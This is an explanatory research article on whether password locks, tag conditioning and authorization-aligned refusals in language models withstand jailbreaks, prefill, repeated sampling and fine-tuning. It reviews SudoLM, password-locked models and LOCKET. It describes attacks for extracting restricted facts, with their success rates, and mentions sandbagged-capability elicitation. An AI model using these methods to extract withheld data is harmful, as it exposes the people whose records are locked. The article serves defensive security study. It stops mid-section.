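# Whether trained-in disclosure restrictions survive prompting attacks and fine-tuning

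## What a trained-in disclosure restriction is and who might attack it

A disclosure restriction is a language model's trained tendency to withhold some of what it knows unless the prompt meets a condition. Suppose a firm wants one assistant for all its staff, including the personnel department. It writes 200 invented staff records, each with a name, a job, a salary and a disciplinary history, marks them all CONFIDENTIAL, and trains a model on them. It then trains the model to give a salary when the prompt contains the right tag or password and to decline politely otherwise. The model does this correctly when the firm tries it out, but the firm has seen only its default behavior and doesn't yet know whether someone determined to extract the salaries could do so without the password.

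The firm invents the records so that nobody's real salary gets out if the restriction fails. Also, since no text about these people existed before, any figure the model gets right must come from the firm's own training or a lucky guess. In *SudoLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a closely similar experiment. They trained models on 200 fictitious author profiles, each with 20 questions and answers, then required a secret key for information about 20 of the authors and left the other 180 open to everyone.

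### The basic terms

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine how likely each next token is. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next token across a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as the staff records. Parametric knowledge is what the model can state from its weights alone, without documents in the prompt. If a clerk pastes Ilse Brandt's record into the prompt and the model repeats her salary from it, the model is not using parametric knowledge.

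A tag is a marker attached to text in training, such as the word CONFIDENTIAL or the name of a department, that the model's output can come to depend on. A password is a secret string that releases the restricted behaviour when it appears in the prompt. An outsider might well guess a tag, but not a good password. Liu and colleagues used ten random tokens, placed in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the user's question). Llama 2, one of the models they trained, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about 10^45 such strings. A sensible attacker therefore looks for a way to release the restricted behaviour without the password.

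A password-locked model performs well when given a password and poorly, or not at all, without it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced these models as a research tool in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. Researchers deliberately hide an ability, then measure how much of it they can recover without the password. Elicitation is any such attempt to make a model show knowledge or ability that it does not show by default. Researchers still use the tool. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) starts from a model trained to answer correctly with the password and incorrectly without it.

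Without the password, a model with a refusal lock declines to answer, while a model with an imitation lock answers as a weaker model would, so a question about Brandt's pay gets a plausible but wrong number. An attacker who sees a refusal learns that there may be something to find.

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model to do what it was trained to decline, for instance by presenting the request as a scene in a play. A prefill is text that the user places at the start of the model's answer, such as "Ilse Brandt's salary is", for the model to continue. A backdoor is a trained behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that in the usual backdoor scenario, a malicious party plants the trigger without the developer's knowledge. A password lock is built the same way, except that the owner plants the trigger, and it releases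 something the owner wants authorised people to have. Liu and colleagues designed their key as a backdoor trigger.

### Absent, suppressed, or reachable only with the key

An employee types "What does Ilse Brandt earn?" and the model replies that it can't share that. This reply is consistent with all three conditions the model could be in.

The model may lack the knowledge, perhaps because the training failed or the firm deployed the wrong version. In that case, the model won't reveal the figure unless a prompt or further training supplies it.

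The knowledge may instead be suppressed. The figure is in the weights and the model doesn't reveal it by default, but something other than the key will bring it out, such as a clever prompt or a little fine-tuning on an unrelated subject.

Alternatively, the knowledge may be reachable only with the key. This is strictly a form of suppressed knowledge, and it is the form the firm believes it has.

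The password produced the figure in the firm's own trial, which rules out absence but doesn't distinguish between the other two conditions. An outside auditor without the password can't even rule out absence. "Only with the key" is a claim about every possible prompt, so one counterexample refutes it, while a thousand failed attacks make it more believable without proving it.

Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A system *exhibits* a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some "reasonable" prompt, one that doesn't itself supply the capability. In their example of translating single French words into English, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not.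 When a working prompt exists but a given party doesn't know it, the capability is *hidden* from that party. The same salary can therefore be hidden from the auditor but not from the personnel department. The password counts as a reasonable prompt because its ten random tokens contain no information about anybody's pay.

This account is about capabilities, though, and a salary is a fact. A model that has lost its skill at algebra may still solve a problem using its other abilities. It can't work out from those abilities that Ilse Brandt earns 61,400, so it has to guess unless it has stored the number.

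That makes facts cleaner test material than skills in one respect. When fine-tuning makes a refusing model competent at a skill, it isn't always clear whether the training uncovered the skill or taught it again, and Greenblatt and colleagues raise this doubt about earlier experiments that undid safety training. An invented salary mostly removes the doubt, because if the fine-tuning examples never contained the figure and the model now states it, the figure was in the weights unless the model guessed it. If a firm has only five pay grades, a guess has a one in five chance of being right, so a tester should ask about fields with many possible values. Scores also need careful interpretation. Liu and colleagues report that Llama2-7B scored 0.281 on the fictitious authors before it had seen any of the profiles and 0.947 after training on them. The scale measures how much of the reference answer's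 wording reappears in the model's answer, so a fluent wrong answer still gets some credit, and a locked model that scores 0.28 may be revealing nothing.

Greenblatt and colleagues locked mainly skills, such as writing code and solving mathematics problems, and their results may not carry over to a list of records. A few examples of good code can plausibly bring back coding in general because coding problems share methods, but no shared method would let a model work out 180 salaries from the other 20.

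### Four levels of access

Some people who extract salary information from the model are not attackers in the ordinary sense. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore et al., 2025), a position paper from Microsoft, describes an employee outside the personnel department who gains access to a model fine-tuned on personnel data and extracts that data "either inadvertently or deliberately", perhaps while drafting an email. What such a person can do depends on their access.

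An attacker with **chat access only** can send messages and read the answers. They can rephrase requests, lie about their job, try known jailbreaks or type the word CONFIDENTIAL. The restriction fails against this attacker if some ordinary message, found with modest effort, has the same effect as the key.

**Chat with prefill or many samples.** The attacker can also write the opening of the model's answer, or ask the same question thousands of times. A prefilled opening skips the point where a refusal normally begins. With repeated questions, if a model leaks with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of at least one leak in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A leak rate of one in a thousand would probably not show up in a short trial, but it gives a 63% chance of at least one leak over a thousand tries. According to the International AI Safety Report (2025), skilled attackers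 succeed about half the time against AI safeguards in general when they have ten attempts.

Repeating a question helps an attacker more against a refusal lock than against an imitation lock. If a model with a refusal lock refuses 999 times and gives a number once, the number is easy to spot. A model with an imitation lock gives false salaries as well as the true one, so the attacker needs some way to tell which is true.

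The provider decides whether this level of access exists. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, a reference page for developers using its Claude models, illustrates prefill with a multiple-choice question whose answer already begins "The best answer is (". On models that don't support prefill, such a request returns an error.

An attacker using a **fine-tuning service** uploads training examples, the provider trains a copy of the model on them, and the attacker then questions the copy. The attacker never sees the weights, and the provider can inspect the uploads. Providers can also withdraw this access. In May 2026 OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had not used it before, and its *Deprecations* page lists 6 January 2027 as the date from which remaining active customers can no longer start new training jobs.

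An attacker who has **the weights** can run the model on their own machine. They can prefill, sample and fine-tune without limit and without anyone watching, and can also read or alter the model's internal computations. Anyone who downloads an openly released model has this access.

Each level of access includes the ones below it, so whoever holds the weights can do everything a chat user can. A restriction that fails in chat therefore fails at every level. But even many failed prompting attacks don't show that a restriction would survive fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes the model itself, while a chat user can only change the input. Greenblatt and colleagues say that the definition of possessing a capability has the same limit, since it leaves out capabilities that users with fine-tuning or weight access could easily bring out.

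A test at a deeper level of access also doesn't show whether a restriction holds at a shallower one. Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to harden their models against jailbreaks, so they call the models a poor fit for judging prompt attacks. Whether the restriction in the firm's model holds therefore depends on who is attacking it, such as the employee at a chat window or the customer with a fine-tuning account. A tester who reports a result has to say which of these people they were playing.

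### A lock inside the model and a check outside it

The firm could have left the records out of training and used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a document store and puts the relevant documents into the prompt. The program can first check the user's name against a list and skip any documents that person may not read. Ordinary software can do this check, whereas a trained-in restriction leaves the decision to the same weights that hold the secret. Models are unreliable both at withholding secrets from unauthorized users and at releasing them to authorized ones. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025) tested whether general-purpose models would release a secret only when given the right password. Several leading models at the time withheld it from every direct request that lacked the password, but often handled fewer than 85%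 of requests correctly when the user did supply it.

Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective*, state the strict standard that an outside check can meet. They call it non-interference. Let *f* be the whole system, *x* a query, *D* the data and *U* the users asking, and write *D_U* for the part of the data that all of them may read. Then for any two datasets *D* and *D′* and any set of outputs *S*:

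$$D_U = D'_U \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr[f(x,D,U)\in S] = \Pr[f(x,D',U)\in S]$$

In the firm's case, deleting all 200 records must leave the probabilities of the answers given to an employee without clearance exactly the same. Retrieval with a permission check passes this test because the records never entered that employee's prompt. A refusal lock fails even when it leaks no salary, because the model declines to discuss Ilse Brandt, whereas a model that had never seen her record would more likely say that it doesn't know her, or make something up. That leak is small, but Wutschitz and colleagues also assume an adversary who has the model's parameters, which depend on the records. They conclude that only people entitled to read the whole training set can safely use a model fine-tuned on it.

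Bhatt and colleagues turn this conclusion into a rule that people may use a model only if they are allowed to read every document it was fine-tuned on. Microsoft uses a version of this rule in Copilot Tuning, a product that lets companies fine-tune models on their own documents. Our firm would have to train one model for the personnel department and another, without the records, for everybody else. The wider the group of users, the fewer documents a model can be fine-tuned on, because every user must be allowed to read all of them.

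Liu and colleagues argue for a single model partly because separate versions multiply the work of training and upkeep. They also reject an external module that selects acceptable answers from a model trained on everything, arguing that any answer might mix private with public knowledge, so the module would refuse far too much. This is a fair objection to output filters. Bhatt and colleagues also object that a filter can't determine whether an answer derives from documents the user isn't allowed to see. For example, a filter that searches for "61,400" will pass "a little over sixty thousand". Neither objection applies to a permission check at retrieval, because the model then has no secret to mix into its answer.

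The difference is greatest when someone copies the model's weights. An output filter stays on the firm's server. With retrieval, the copied model contains no staff records. With a trained-in restriction, the copy includes both the restriction and the 200 salaries. The firm can't easily remove the salaries beforehand. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) calls it nearly impossible to separate privileged knowledge cleanly from a model's shared abilities without degrading the model.

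## How models are trained to withhold knowledge without a tag or password

A firm that puts staff records into a model's weights can choose among three training recipes. It can place a tag in front of the records during pretraining. It can fine-tune the model on good answers with a password and poor answers without one, which is called password-locking. Or it can train the model to prefer answering when the key is present and refusing when it's absent, which Liu and colleagues call authorization alignment. An attacker without the key starts from an ordinary prompt, so it matters a great deal how each recipe trains the model to respond to one.

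### Tags in pretraining

Developers already put tags in pretraining text, though they do it to make training more efficient and not to keep secrets. StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an openly released model with 196 billion parameters, describes one such scheme. StepFun gave every training document a short readable label with its type (code, book, paper or web page), language, subject area and source. Write *M* for the label and *x* for the document. The model trains on the two joined together, *s* = [*M*; *x*]. For roughly the first 3.8 trillion of 17.2 trillion tokens, the training minimised

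$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|s|} \log P_\theta(s_t \mid s_{<t})$$

This is the usual pretraining loss. Each token in the sequence adds a penalty, which is small if the model gave that token a high probability and large if it didn't. The label's own tokens count too, so the model learns to predict labels as well as text. After that, StepFun kept the label in front of each document but stopped counting its tokens:

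$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|x|} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid M, x_{<t})$$

StepFun's hypothesis was that the model had by then learned to use the label, so all the training pressure could go to the document.

Suppose the label reads "Source: personnel. CONFIDENTIAL" and the document gives Ilse Brandt's salary as 61,400. Both formulas reward a high probability for "61,400" when the label comes first. Neither has a term for the same sentence without the label, so neither penalizes a model that gives the salary to anyone who asks. Because the labeled and unlabeled versions share almost all their words, training that makes the salary likely in the first will probably make it more likely in the second.

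Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, studied what happens when the label is missing. They built 32 artificial grammars by choosing between two sets of rules at each of five points, and used those choices as the metadata. They trained some models on strings that came with metadata half the time and blank placeholders the other half, and trained comparison models with placeholders only. They then gave each model the beginning of a string, without metadata, and counted how often it completed the string grammatically.

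| Length of untagged prompt | Trained without metadata | Trained with three of the five choices | Trained with all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 81% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 tokens | 83% | 88% | 74% |
| 25 tokens | 82% | 88% | 83% |

At five tokens the metadata looks like a very effective lock, but five more tokens of ordinary text mostly undo it. Higuchi and colleagues explain the pattern by splitting the prediction in two. With *x* for the prompt, *y* for the continuation and *j* for the metadata,

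$$p(y \mid x) = \int p(y \mid x, j)\, p(j \mid x)\, dj$$

To continue an untagged prompt, the model in effect infers the metadata from the prompt and then writes what fits. Training with metadata makes the writing easier to learn but leaves the model worse at inferring the metadata. Higuchi and colleagues checked this by training simple classifiers to recover the metadata from the models' internal activations. With five-token prompts, the classifiers did about as well as chance on the models that had seen three or five of the choices. By 50 or 100 tokens, most of the gap had closed.

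A model can probably infer the tag more easily from a personnel record than from a string of symbols. If Ilse Brandt's name appears only in confidential documents, the name alone is good evidence for the tag. Suppose the model assigns a 90% probability to "confidential" after reading an untagged question about her, and would state her correct salary 95% of the time with the tag in place. It would then state the salary without the tag at least 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 86% of the time. These numbers are invented to illustrate the formula, and Higuchi's models were learning grammars, not hiding facts. Still, the effect hurts the firm, because an attacker can make the tag easier to infer by writing a prompt that resembles a personnel file.

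The idea of conditioning pretraining on a tag is several years old. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues scored pieces of training text with an automatic judge and trained models to predict the text given its score. Of the five training objectives they compared, this one gave the best trade-off between following human preferences and keeping the model capable. One kind of text they treated as undesirable was personally identifiable information, which is close to our firm's problem. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), describes the method. The developer puts a marker meaning "good" before each sentence or line that scores above a threshold and a marker meaning "bad" before the rest, then conditions on the good marker to produce acceptable text. In the tests on toxicity and personal information, the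 sampling program also sets the probability of both markers to zero so that the model can't write them.

Such a model has still learned to predict the bad text, because the loss includes those sentences. The sampling program blocks the markers, so anyone with the weights can use a different program and start the prompt with the bad marker.

Labels can also control access from outside the model, for example through a permission check at retrieval. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a guarantee similar to non-interference for a system that removes unauthorised records before they reach the model. According to the paper, the proof fails if the system relies on a shared neural network that has already learned from the excluded text. Pretraining on tagged records produces such a network.

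### Password-locking

Greenblatt and colleagues train the default behaviour directly. Their training set has two parts:

$$D_{\text{lock}} = \{(x,y) \mid x \sim \mathcal{D},\ y \sim \pi^{\text{weak}}(x)\} \;\cup\; \{(\text{pwd}+x+\text{pwd},\, y) \mid x \sim \mathcal{D},\ y \sim \pi^{\text{strong}}(x)\}$$

Here *x* is a question from a set 𝒟, and π^weak and π^strong are a weak and a strong model. In the first part, the weak model answers unmodified questions. In the second, the password appears before and after each question, and the strong model answers. Both parts use the same kind of question, so only the password reliably indicates which model's answer follows.

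For the coding task, Greenblatt and colleagues went through these steps:

1. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-7B-Coder, a programming model, on solutions by GPT-4. This gave them the strong model.
2. They fine-tuned Pythia-1B, a much smaller model, to imitate the strong one. Without this step the small model often made no real attempt at the problem, which would have made the lock easy to notice.
3. They collected answers from both models and trained the original DeepSeek model on the two-part set.

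The researchers used 40% of the 3,837 coding problems (about 1,535) for the locking step and kept the rest for training the weak model, trying to undo the lock, and testing. They changed the method for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, by using the correct answers as the strong answers. Each MMLU prompt also contained one example question with its correct answer. The locked model therefore had to learn to answer badly even with a correct example in the prompt.

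Training uses the ordinary next-token loss, so for a question without the password the penalty is −log *p*(weak answer | *x*). Lowering it makes the weak answer more probable and leaves less probability for the strong one. Unlike pretraining tags, this method penalizes the model for giving good answers without the password, which is absent from half of the examples. However, the penalty applies only to questions resembling those in 𝒟, and it doesn't prevent later training from changing the model. Greenblatt and colleagues could undo most of their own locks by fine-tuning on a few good answers.

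To lock salaries in the same way, the firm would need a source of bad answers, and the obvious one is the same model before it was trained on any staff records. That model might make up a salary of 48,000 for Brandt, and the firm would then train the locked model to answer 48,000 unless the password is present. If the firm reuses that figure throughout training, the locked model will probably memorise two salaries for Brandt. If the firm generates a new figure each time, the locked model should learn to spread its answers over a range, and will occasionally give the true salary by chance.

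### Authorization alignment in SudoLM

Liu and colleagues wanted the model to refuse to answer unless it was given the key. For the fictitious authors, they first fine-tuned each model on all 200 profiles in the TOFU dataset until it had memorised them. Then they trained it on pairs of responses to the same question, one preferred and one rejected.

| Question | Key in system prompt | Preferred response | Rejected response |
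|---|---|---|---|
| About one of the 20 restricted authors | Yes | Detailed answer | Refusal |
| About one of the 20 restricted authors | No | Refusal | Detailed answer |
| About one of the 180 open authors | Not needed | Detailed answer | Refusal |

The loss comes from direct preference optimisation, a common method of training a model on such pairs. It tracks how much more probable the model has come to find each response *y* to a prompt *c*:

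$$g(y \mid c) = \log \frac{f_\theta(y \mid c)}{f_{\text{ref}}(y \mid c)}$$

*f_θ* is the model in training and *f_ref* is a frozen copy from before this stage. With *y_w* for the preferred response, *y_l* for the rejected one and λ for the key, the loss for a restricted question with the key is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{priv}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w \mid \lambda, x) - g(y_l \mid \lambda, x)\,]\big)$$

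σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the frozen copy. The loss falls when the preferred response gains more than the rejected one. For public questions, Liu and colleagues use the same formula without λ, and they write the total as *L*_priv + *L*_pub.

This total has no term for a restricted question *without* the key. Taken literally, it would never teach the model to refuse anything. Liu and colleagues do state elsewhere that the preferred response in that case is a refusal, and their models did learn to refuse, so the actual training presumably included those pairs. Anyone who reimplements the method from the printed loss should add the missing term:

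$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(\text{refusal} \mid x) - g(\text{answer} \mid x)\,]\big), \quad x \text{ restricted}$$

This term trains the default behaviour directly, as password-locking does. But it only compares two responses, and it flattens out once the refusal is well ahead. When the quantity inside σ reaches 5, the factor that scales the weight updates is below 1% of its maximum. Training then nearly stops, whether or not the salary's probability is close to zero. The comparison also covers other wordings of the same fact only to the extent that the model generalises from its training pairs.

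The key's placement affected how the model responded. When Liu and colleagues put the key, a sequence of random tokens, in the user's message instead of the system prompt, a fine-tuned Llama 3 model tried to interpret it. In their example, a patient asks about rough teeth after a whitening treatment, and the model tries to work out which languages the tokens come from.

Liu and colleagues also locked a whole subject, medicine. They took about 7,320 exchanges between patients and doctors on an online forum, trained on 80% of them, and tested on the rest. GPT-4 wrote 1,000 non-medical questions to serve as public ones. The models already knew much of the medical material. Llama2-7B, graded by GPT-4, scored 75.4 on the medical questions before this training and 84.1 after it with the key. The test therefore shows whether a model can learn to decline a subject, but it is weaker evidence of whether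 a model can keep a particular secret.

Liu and colleagues report accuracy, precision and recall for each model. They count a response as correct if the model refuses a restricted question asked without the key, or gives a detailed answer to any other question. Overall accuracy on the TOFU authors ranges from 94.75% to 98.13%, but few of the test questions called for a refusal. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 4,400 questions, of which only 400 were restricted questions asked without the key. A model that answered every question would therefore get 4,000 right, or 90.91%, which is the accuracy Liu and colleagues report for the unlocked model.

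One can work backwards from precision and recall to how often each locked model answered when it should have refused. The results are much less comfortable:

| Model | Medical: overall accuracy | Medical: answered without the key | TOFU: overall accuracy | TOFU: answered without the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 99.70% | 0.75% | 96.09% | 17% (69 of 400) |
| Llama2-13B | 100% | 0% | 98.13% | 1% (5 of 400) |
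| Llama3-8B | 99.80% | 0.5% | 94.75% | 11% (43 of 400) |

A detailed answer may be wrong, so answering doesn't always mean leaking, and the published scores don't show how many of these 69 or 43 answers were right. But nobody was attacking the model. These were plain questions, apparently the same ones that Liu and colleagues used in training. This is the most worrying result in the paper for our firm, because we want to restrict some facts about some people, which looks like the TOFU test. A model can recognise a medical question by its subject, but to pick out 20 authors from 200 it has to learn whose names are on the list.

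The lock did little other damage. With the key, Llama2-7B scored 0.933 on the 20 restricted authors, compared with 0.947 before the lock. Memorising the profiles of all 200 invented authors evidently reduced the model's general ability more than the lock did. Its MMLU score fell from 45.8 to 42.3 after it memorised them and was 42.6 after the lock.

### What the wrong-key test covers

Liu and colleagues tested the lock with random wrong keys, ten each of 5, 10 and 20 tokens. They report that every model refused every restricted question asked with a wrong key, in both the medical and the author tasks.

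The training data, as Liu and colleagues describe it, contains questions with the right key and questions with no key, but none with a wrong key. A model could therefore have learned a simpler rule, that any gibberish in the system prompt unlocks the answers. The test with wrong keys is decent evidence that these models didn't, so an attacker who types random strings in the hope of hitting the right key is unlikely to succeed.

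Liu and colleagues go further and conclude that access requires an exact match, "with no approximation in access control". Their test can't really support that. With Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a random ten-token string has about a 0.03% chance of having even one token of the true key in the right place, so the test almost certainly never included a near miss, such as the true key with one token changed or two swapped. Near misses matter because, if each correct token made the model slightly more likely to answer, an attacker who could measure the change could find the key one token at a time, in at most 10 × 32,000 = 320,000 tries. Thirty keys is also a small sample. If one random string in fifty worked, all thirty tries would still fail more than half the time.

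The wrong-key result is also odd given the result with no key. Llama2-7B seems to have answered 69 of the 400 restricted author questions when the system prompt contained no key, but none when it contained a wrong one. A strange string may make refusal more likely, or the two tests may have used different questions.

All of this concerns the key, λ. A jailbreak instead changes the question, *x*, for instance by asking for a short story in which a payroll clerk reads out Ilse Brandt's salary. Liu and colleagues trained and tested refusals on straightforward questions, so their results don't show how the model would respond to the story request. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, *f_θ*, and may remove the refusals it learned. Liu and colleagues tested neither attack, so a firm would be seriously mistaken to treat robustness against key guessing as general robustness.

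### Refusing or answering badly

Refusal locks are simpler to build because they need only a few polite refusal sentences, with no weak model or invented salaries. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) uses a minimal version of this design. Each training question appears once with a key and the right answer, and once without a key and with a single marker meaning "blocked". The model trains on both versions with ordinary next-token loss. The method also scrambles the model's internal states with a secret held on the server, and the paper describes the result as "access control, not cryptographic secrecy of content".

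Testers can easily count refusals, and refusals don't mislead the firm's own staff. A personnel officer who forgets the password gets a refusal and goes to look for it, but with an imitation lock the same officer gets a wrong salary and may put it in a contract.

A refusal lock may also be shallower. All ten of the refusals that Liu and colleagues wrote for medical questions start with "I'm sorry" or "I'm really sorry", so a large part of what the model has to learn is that opening. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, cite earlier findings that safety training is brittle because it mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. If the same is true of a refusal lock, an attacker needs to do little more than get the model past its opening words. In an imitation lock, the poor answer differs from the good one throughout, perhaps over hundreds of tokens for a long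 program. This advantage largely disappears when the secret is a salary, because a salary is a single number.

The imitation lock appeals to researchers for a different reason: it avoids the constant refusals that would alert an auditor. Greenblatt and colleagues never proposed it as a way to protect records.

### The evidence on confidentiality tags

No published study appears to have tagged confidential text during pretraining and then attacked the resulting model with jailbreaks or fine-tuning. Any judgement about whether such tags would withstand these attacks has to be based on studies of fine-tuned locks and experiments with other kinds of tag.

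In the closest experiment, Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters from scratch. Wherever an automatic scorer had marked a passage of the training text as unsafe, they scattered a special warning token through it, at 5% of the passage's length. When the model later generates text, a search program compares several continuations at each step and discards the half most likely to lead to the warning token.

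Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on GSM8K, a set of harmless school mathematics problems, and measured the attack success rate, here the share of harmful requests the model complied with. The rate was about 8%, compared with about 30% for a model that had ordinary pretraining and was trained with the warning token only in later instruction tuning. So the tag's effect seems to last better when training includes the tag from the beginning.

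The tag accounts for only part of the difference. Maini and colleagues' safety pretraining also included harmful web pages rewritten as educational material, examples of refusals, and moral lessons. Without the tag, those measures lowered the attack success rate from 38.8% to 20.0%, which leaves roughly 12 points for the tag and the search program together. The extra material also showed the model how to handle harmful subjects when no warning token was present, which a model can't learn from the word CONFIDENTIAL alone in front of a staff record.

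Maini and colleagues use the tag to steer the model away from certain text for every user, whereas our firm wants the tag to release the text to some users. A model's refusal to write a threat also doesn't show whether it would withhold a number it has memorised. Maini and colleagues argue that training a model to behave well after pretraining only redirects or suppresses what it has learned.

Greenblatt and colleagues also locked some models from scratch on a toy task, and these behaved broadly like the fine-tuned ones. Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026) keep private data in separate add-on weights. In *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, they describe token-gated access control as "still in [its] infancy" and short of empirical validation.

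A direct test would not be hard to design, at least for a small model. A researcher would pretrain one model on invented salary records under a confidentiality tag and a second on the same records untagged. The researcher would then ask both models for the salaries, using plain questions and prompts that look like personnel files, and ask again after fine-tuning both on something harmless. If the tagged model revealed the salaries about as often as the untagged one, the tag would not have protected them.

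## Whether the restriction holds against jailbreaks and other prompts

Someone who lacks the tag can write a prompt that resembles the text the tag used to introduce, and the model may respond to the resemblance. For a restriction that rests only on tags in pretraining, a short calculation shows how well this could work. Let *c* mean "this is confidential text", *s* the secret (Ilse Brandt's salary) and *x* the prompt. The probability that the model writes the secret is

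$$P(s \mid x) = P(c \mid x)\,P(s \mid x, c) + P(\text{not } c \mid x)\,P(s \mid x, \text{not } c)$$

This is the formula Higuchi and colleagues used for untagged prompts, simplified to two kinds of text. The tag leads the model to disclose the salary because it raises *P*(*c* | *x*) close to 1. Anything else in the prompt that raises *P*(*c* | *x*) also makes disclosure more likely.

In an invented example, one in a thousand passages of the training text is confidential, so the odds that a given passage is confidential start at 1 to 999. An attacker types the opening lines of a personnel form, which are 1,000 times more likely to appear in confidential text than in other text. By Bayes' rule, the odds become 1,000 to 999, a probability of about 0.50. If the model states the salary 80% of the time when it is continuing confidential text and never otherwise, each sample reveals the salary with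 probability 0.50 × 0.8 = 0.40. The chance of at least one leak in 20 independent samples is then 1 − 0.6^20, which is over 0.999.

| How much likelier the prompt is in confidential text | *P*(*c* given *x*) | Leak in one sample | At least one leak in 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No likelier | 0.001 | 0.0008 | 0.016 |
| 10 times | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.15 |
| 100 times | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 times | 0.50 | 0.40 | over 0.999 |

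A prompt needs only three features to reach a factor of 1,000, if each is ten times more common in personnel files and they occur independently of one another. These could be the form's layout, a staff number and the phrase "pay grade". The attacker needs to know what a personnel file looks like, but doesn't need to know the tag.

The calculation assumes that the model predicts text as it stood in the training data, which is no longer true after explicit refusal training. The model has then learned to decline when a question concerns the restricted records and the key is missing, so it no longer continues a personnel form the way the original files did. A prompt that looks more like a personnel file might even make a refusal more likely. The attacker now has to make the situation look like one in which the model answers. Nobody can work out from the training text which prompts would do that,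 so the only way to find out is to attack some locked models.

### Attacks on password-based refusal locks

He, Duddu and Asokan (2025), in *LOCKET*, did this for a commercial use, in which a chatbot provider sells features such as mathematics separately and the model should decline whatever a customer hasn't paid for. They took three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and locked one feature at a time: mathematics, SQL database queries, summaries of conversations, or the general-knowledge questions of the MMLU exam. To compare with their own method, they also built password locks like those of Greenblatt and colleagues, but trained the models to refuse, rather than answer badly, when the password was missing.

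They used four kinds of attack, which differ in what the attacker needs. A many-shot attack fills the prompt with questions from the restricted area that already have answers, so that answering looks like the established pattern. Anyone with a chat window can do this. GCG searches for a string of characters that, when added to the request, makes the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. The search uses the model's gradients (how the output would shift with small changes to the input), so the attacker needs the weights of the locked model or of a similar one on which to prepare the string. In TAP, a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request, drops the versions that do badly and writes new variations of the rest. AutoDAN-Turbo also uses a language model to write the attacks, and it builds up a stock of strategies that have worked.

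The table gives the attack success rate, measured on 1,000 questions per feature. The nine tests cover four features on DeepSeek-7B-Math, four on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and SQL on DeepSeek-7B-Coder. The middle column gives the general knowledge results, first for DeepSeek and then for Llama.

| Attack | Password lock, all nine tests | Password lock, general knowledge only | Adversarially trained adapter, all nine tests |
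|---|---|---|---|
| Many-shot | 0.12–0.92 | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.00–0.02 |
| GCG | 0.25–0.87 | 0.65 and 0.39 | 0.01–0.03 |
| TAP | 0.55–0.94 | 0.78 and 0.59 | 0.02–0.03 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.68–0.97 | 0.89 and 0.68 | 0.03–0.05 |

These results are bad for the password locks. On general knowledge, the feature most like a list of staff records, the many-shot attack did poorly, but the two attacks that use a language model, neither of which requires access to the weights, got past the refusal more than half the time.

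Some features of the set-up favoured the attacker. He and colleagues had a supply of restricted questions and their answers for the many-shot attack, whereas someone after the firm's salaries would have few or none to show the model. They also gave TAP the correct answer as its target, which an outsider wouldn't know. Simple tricks, such as claiming an emergency, didn't work against either kind of lock. An employee who tried a line or two in the chat window would therefore probably have failed against these models, but someone running an automated attack would probably have succeeded.

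The password locks also worked poorly. When He and colleagues locked mathematics in the Llama model, they damaged two of the three features that were meant to stay open. Its SQL score fell from 0.88 to 0.01 and its MMLU score from 0.67 to 0.06, while its score for summarising conversations fell only from 0.32 to 0.26. When they locked mathematics and SQL together in DeepSeek-7B-Math, the model still scored 0.35 on mathematics without the password, against 0.40 before any locking. A more careful developer might do better. But 90% of many-shot attempts got past the mathematics lock in that same Llama model, so a lock that damages other abilities isn't necessarily hard to bypass.

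### Counting right answers

He et al. counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no refusal words such as "sorry", "I cannot" or "unable". A reply can pass this test without providing what the lock protects. DeepSeek-7B-Math gets only 40% of the mathematics problems right without a lock, so when AutoDAN-Turbo scored 0.95 on that feature, more than half of the "successful" replies were probably wrong. The measure can also undercount successes, since a reply that apologises and then gives the answer counts as a refusal.

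Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the gap. They made models refuse harmless subjects with known answers, either by an instruction in the system prompt or by fine-tuning on refusals. The subjects were school mathematics and biology questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons. This is a refusal lock without a key. They then ran eight attacks and recorded two things for each: how often the model gave any answer, and how often the answers it gave were right. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that the attack destroys:

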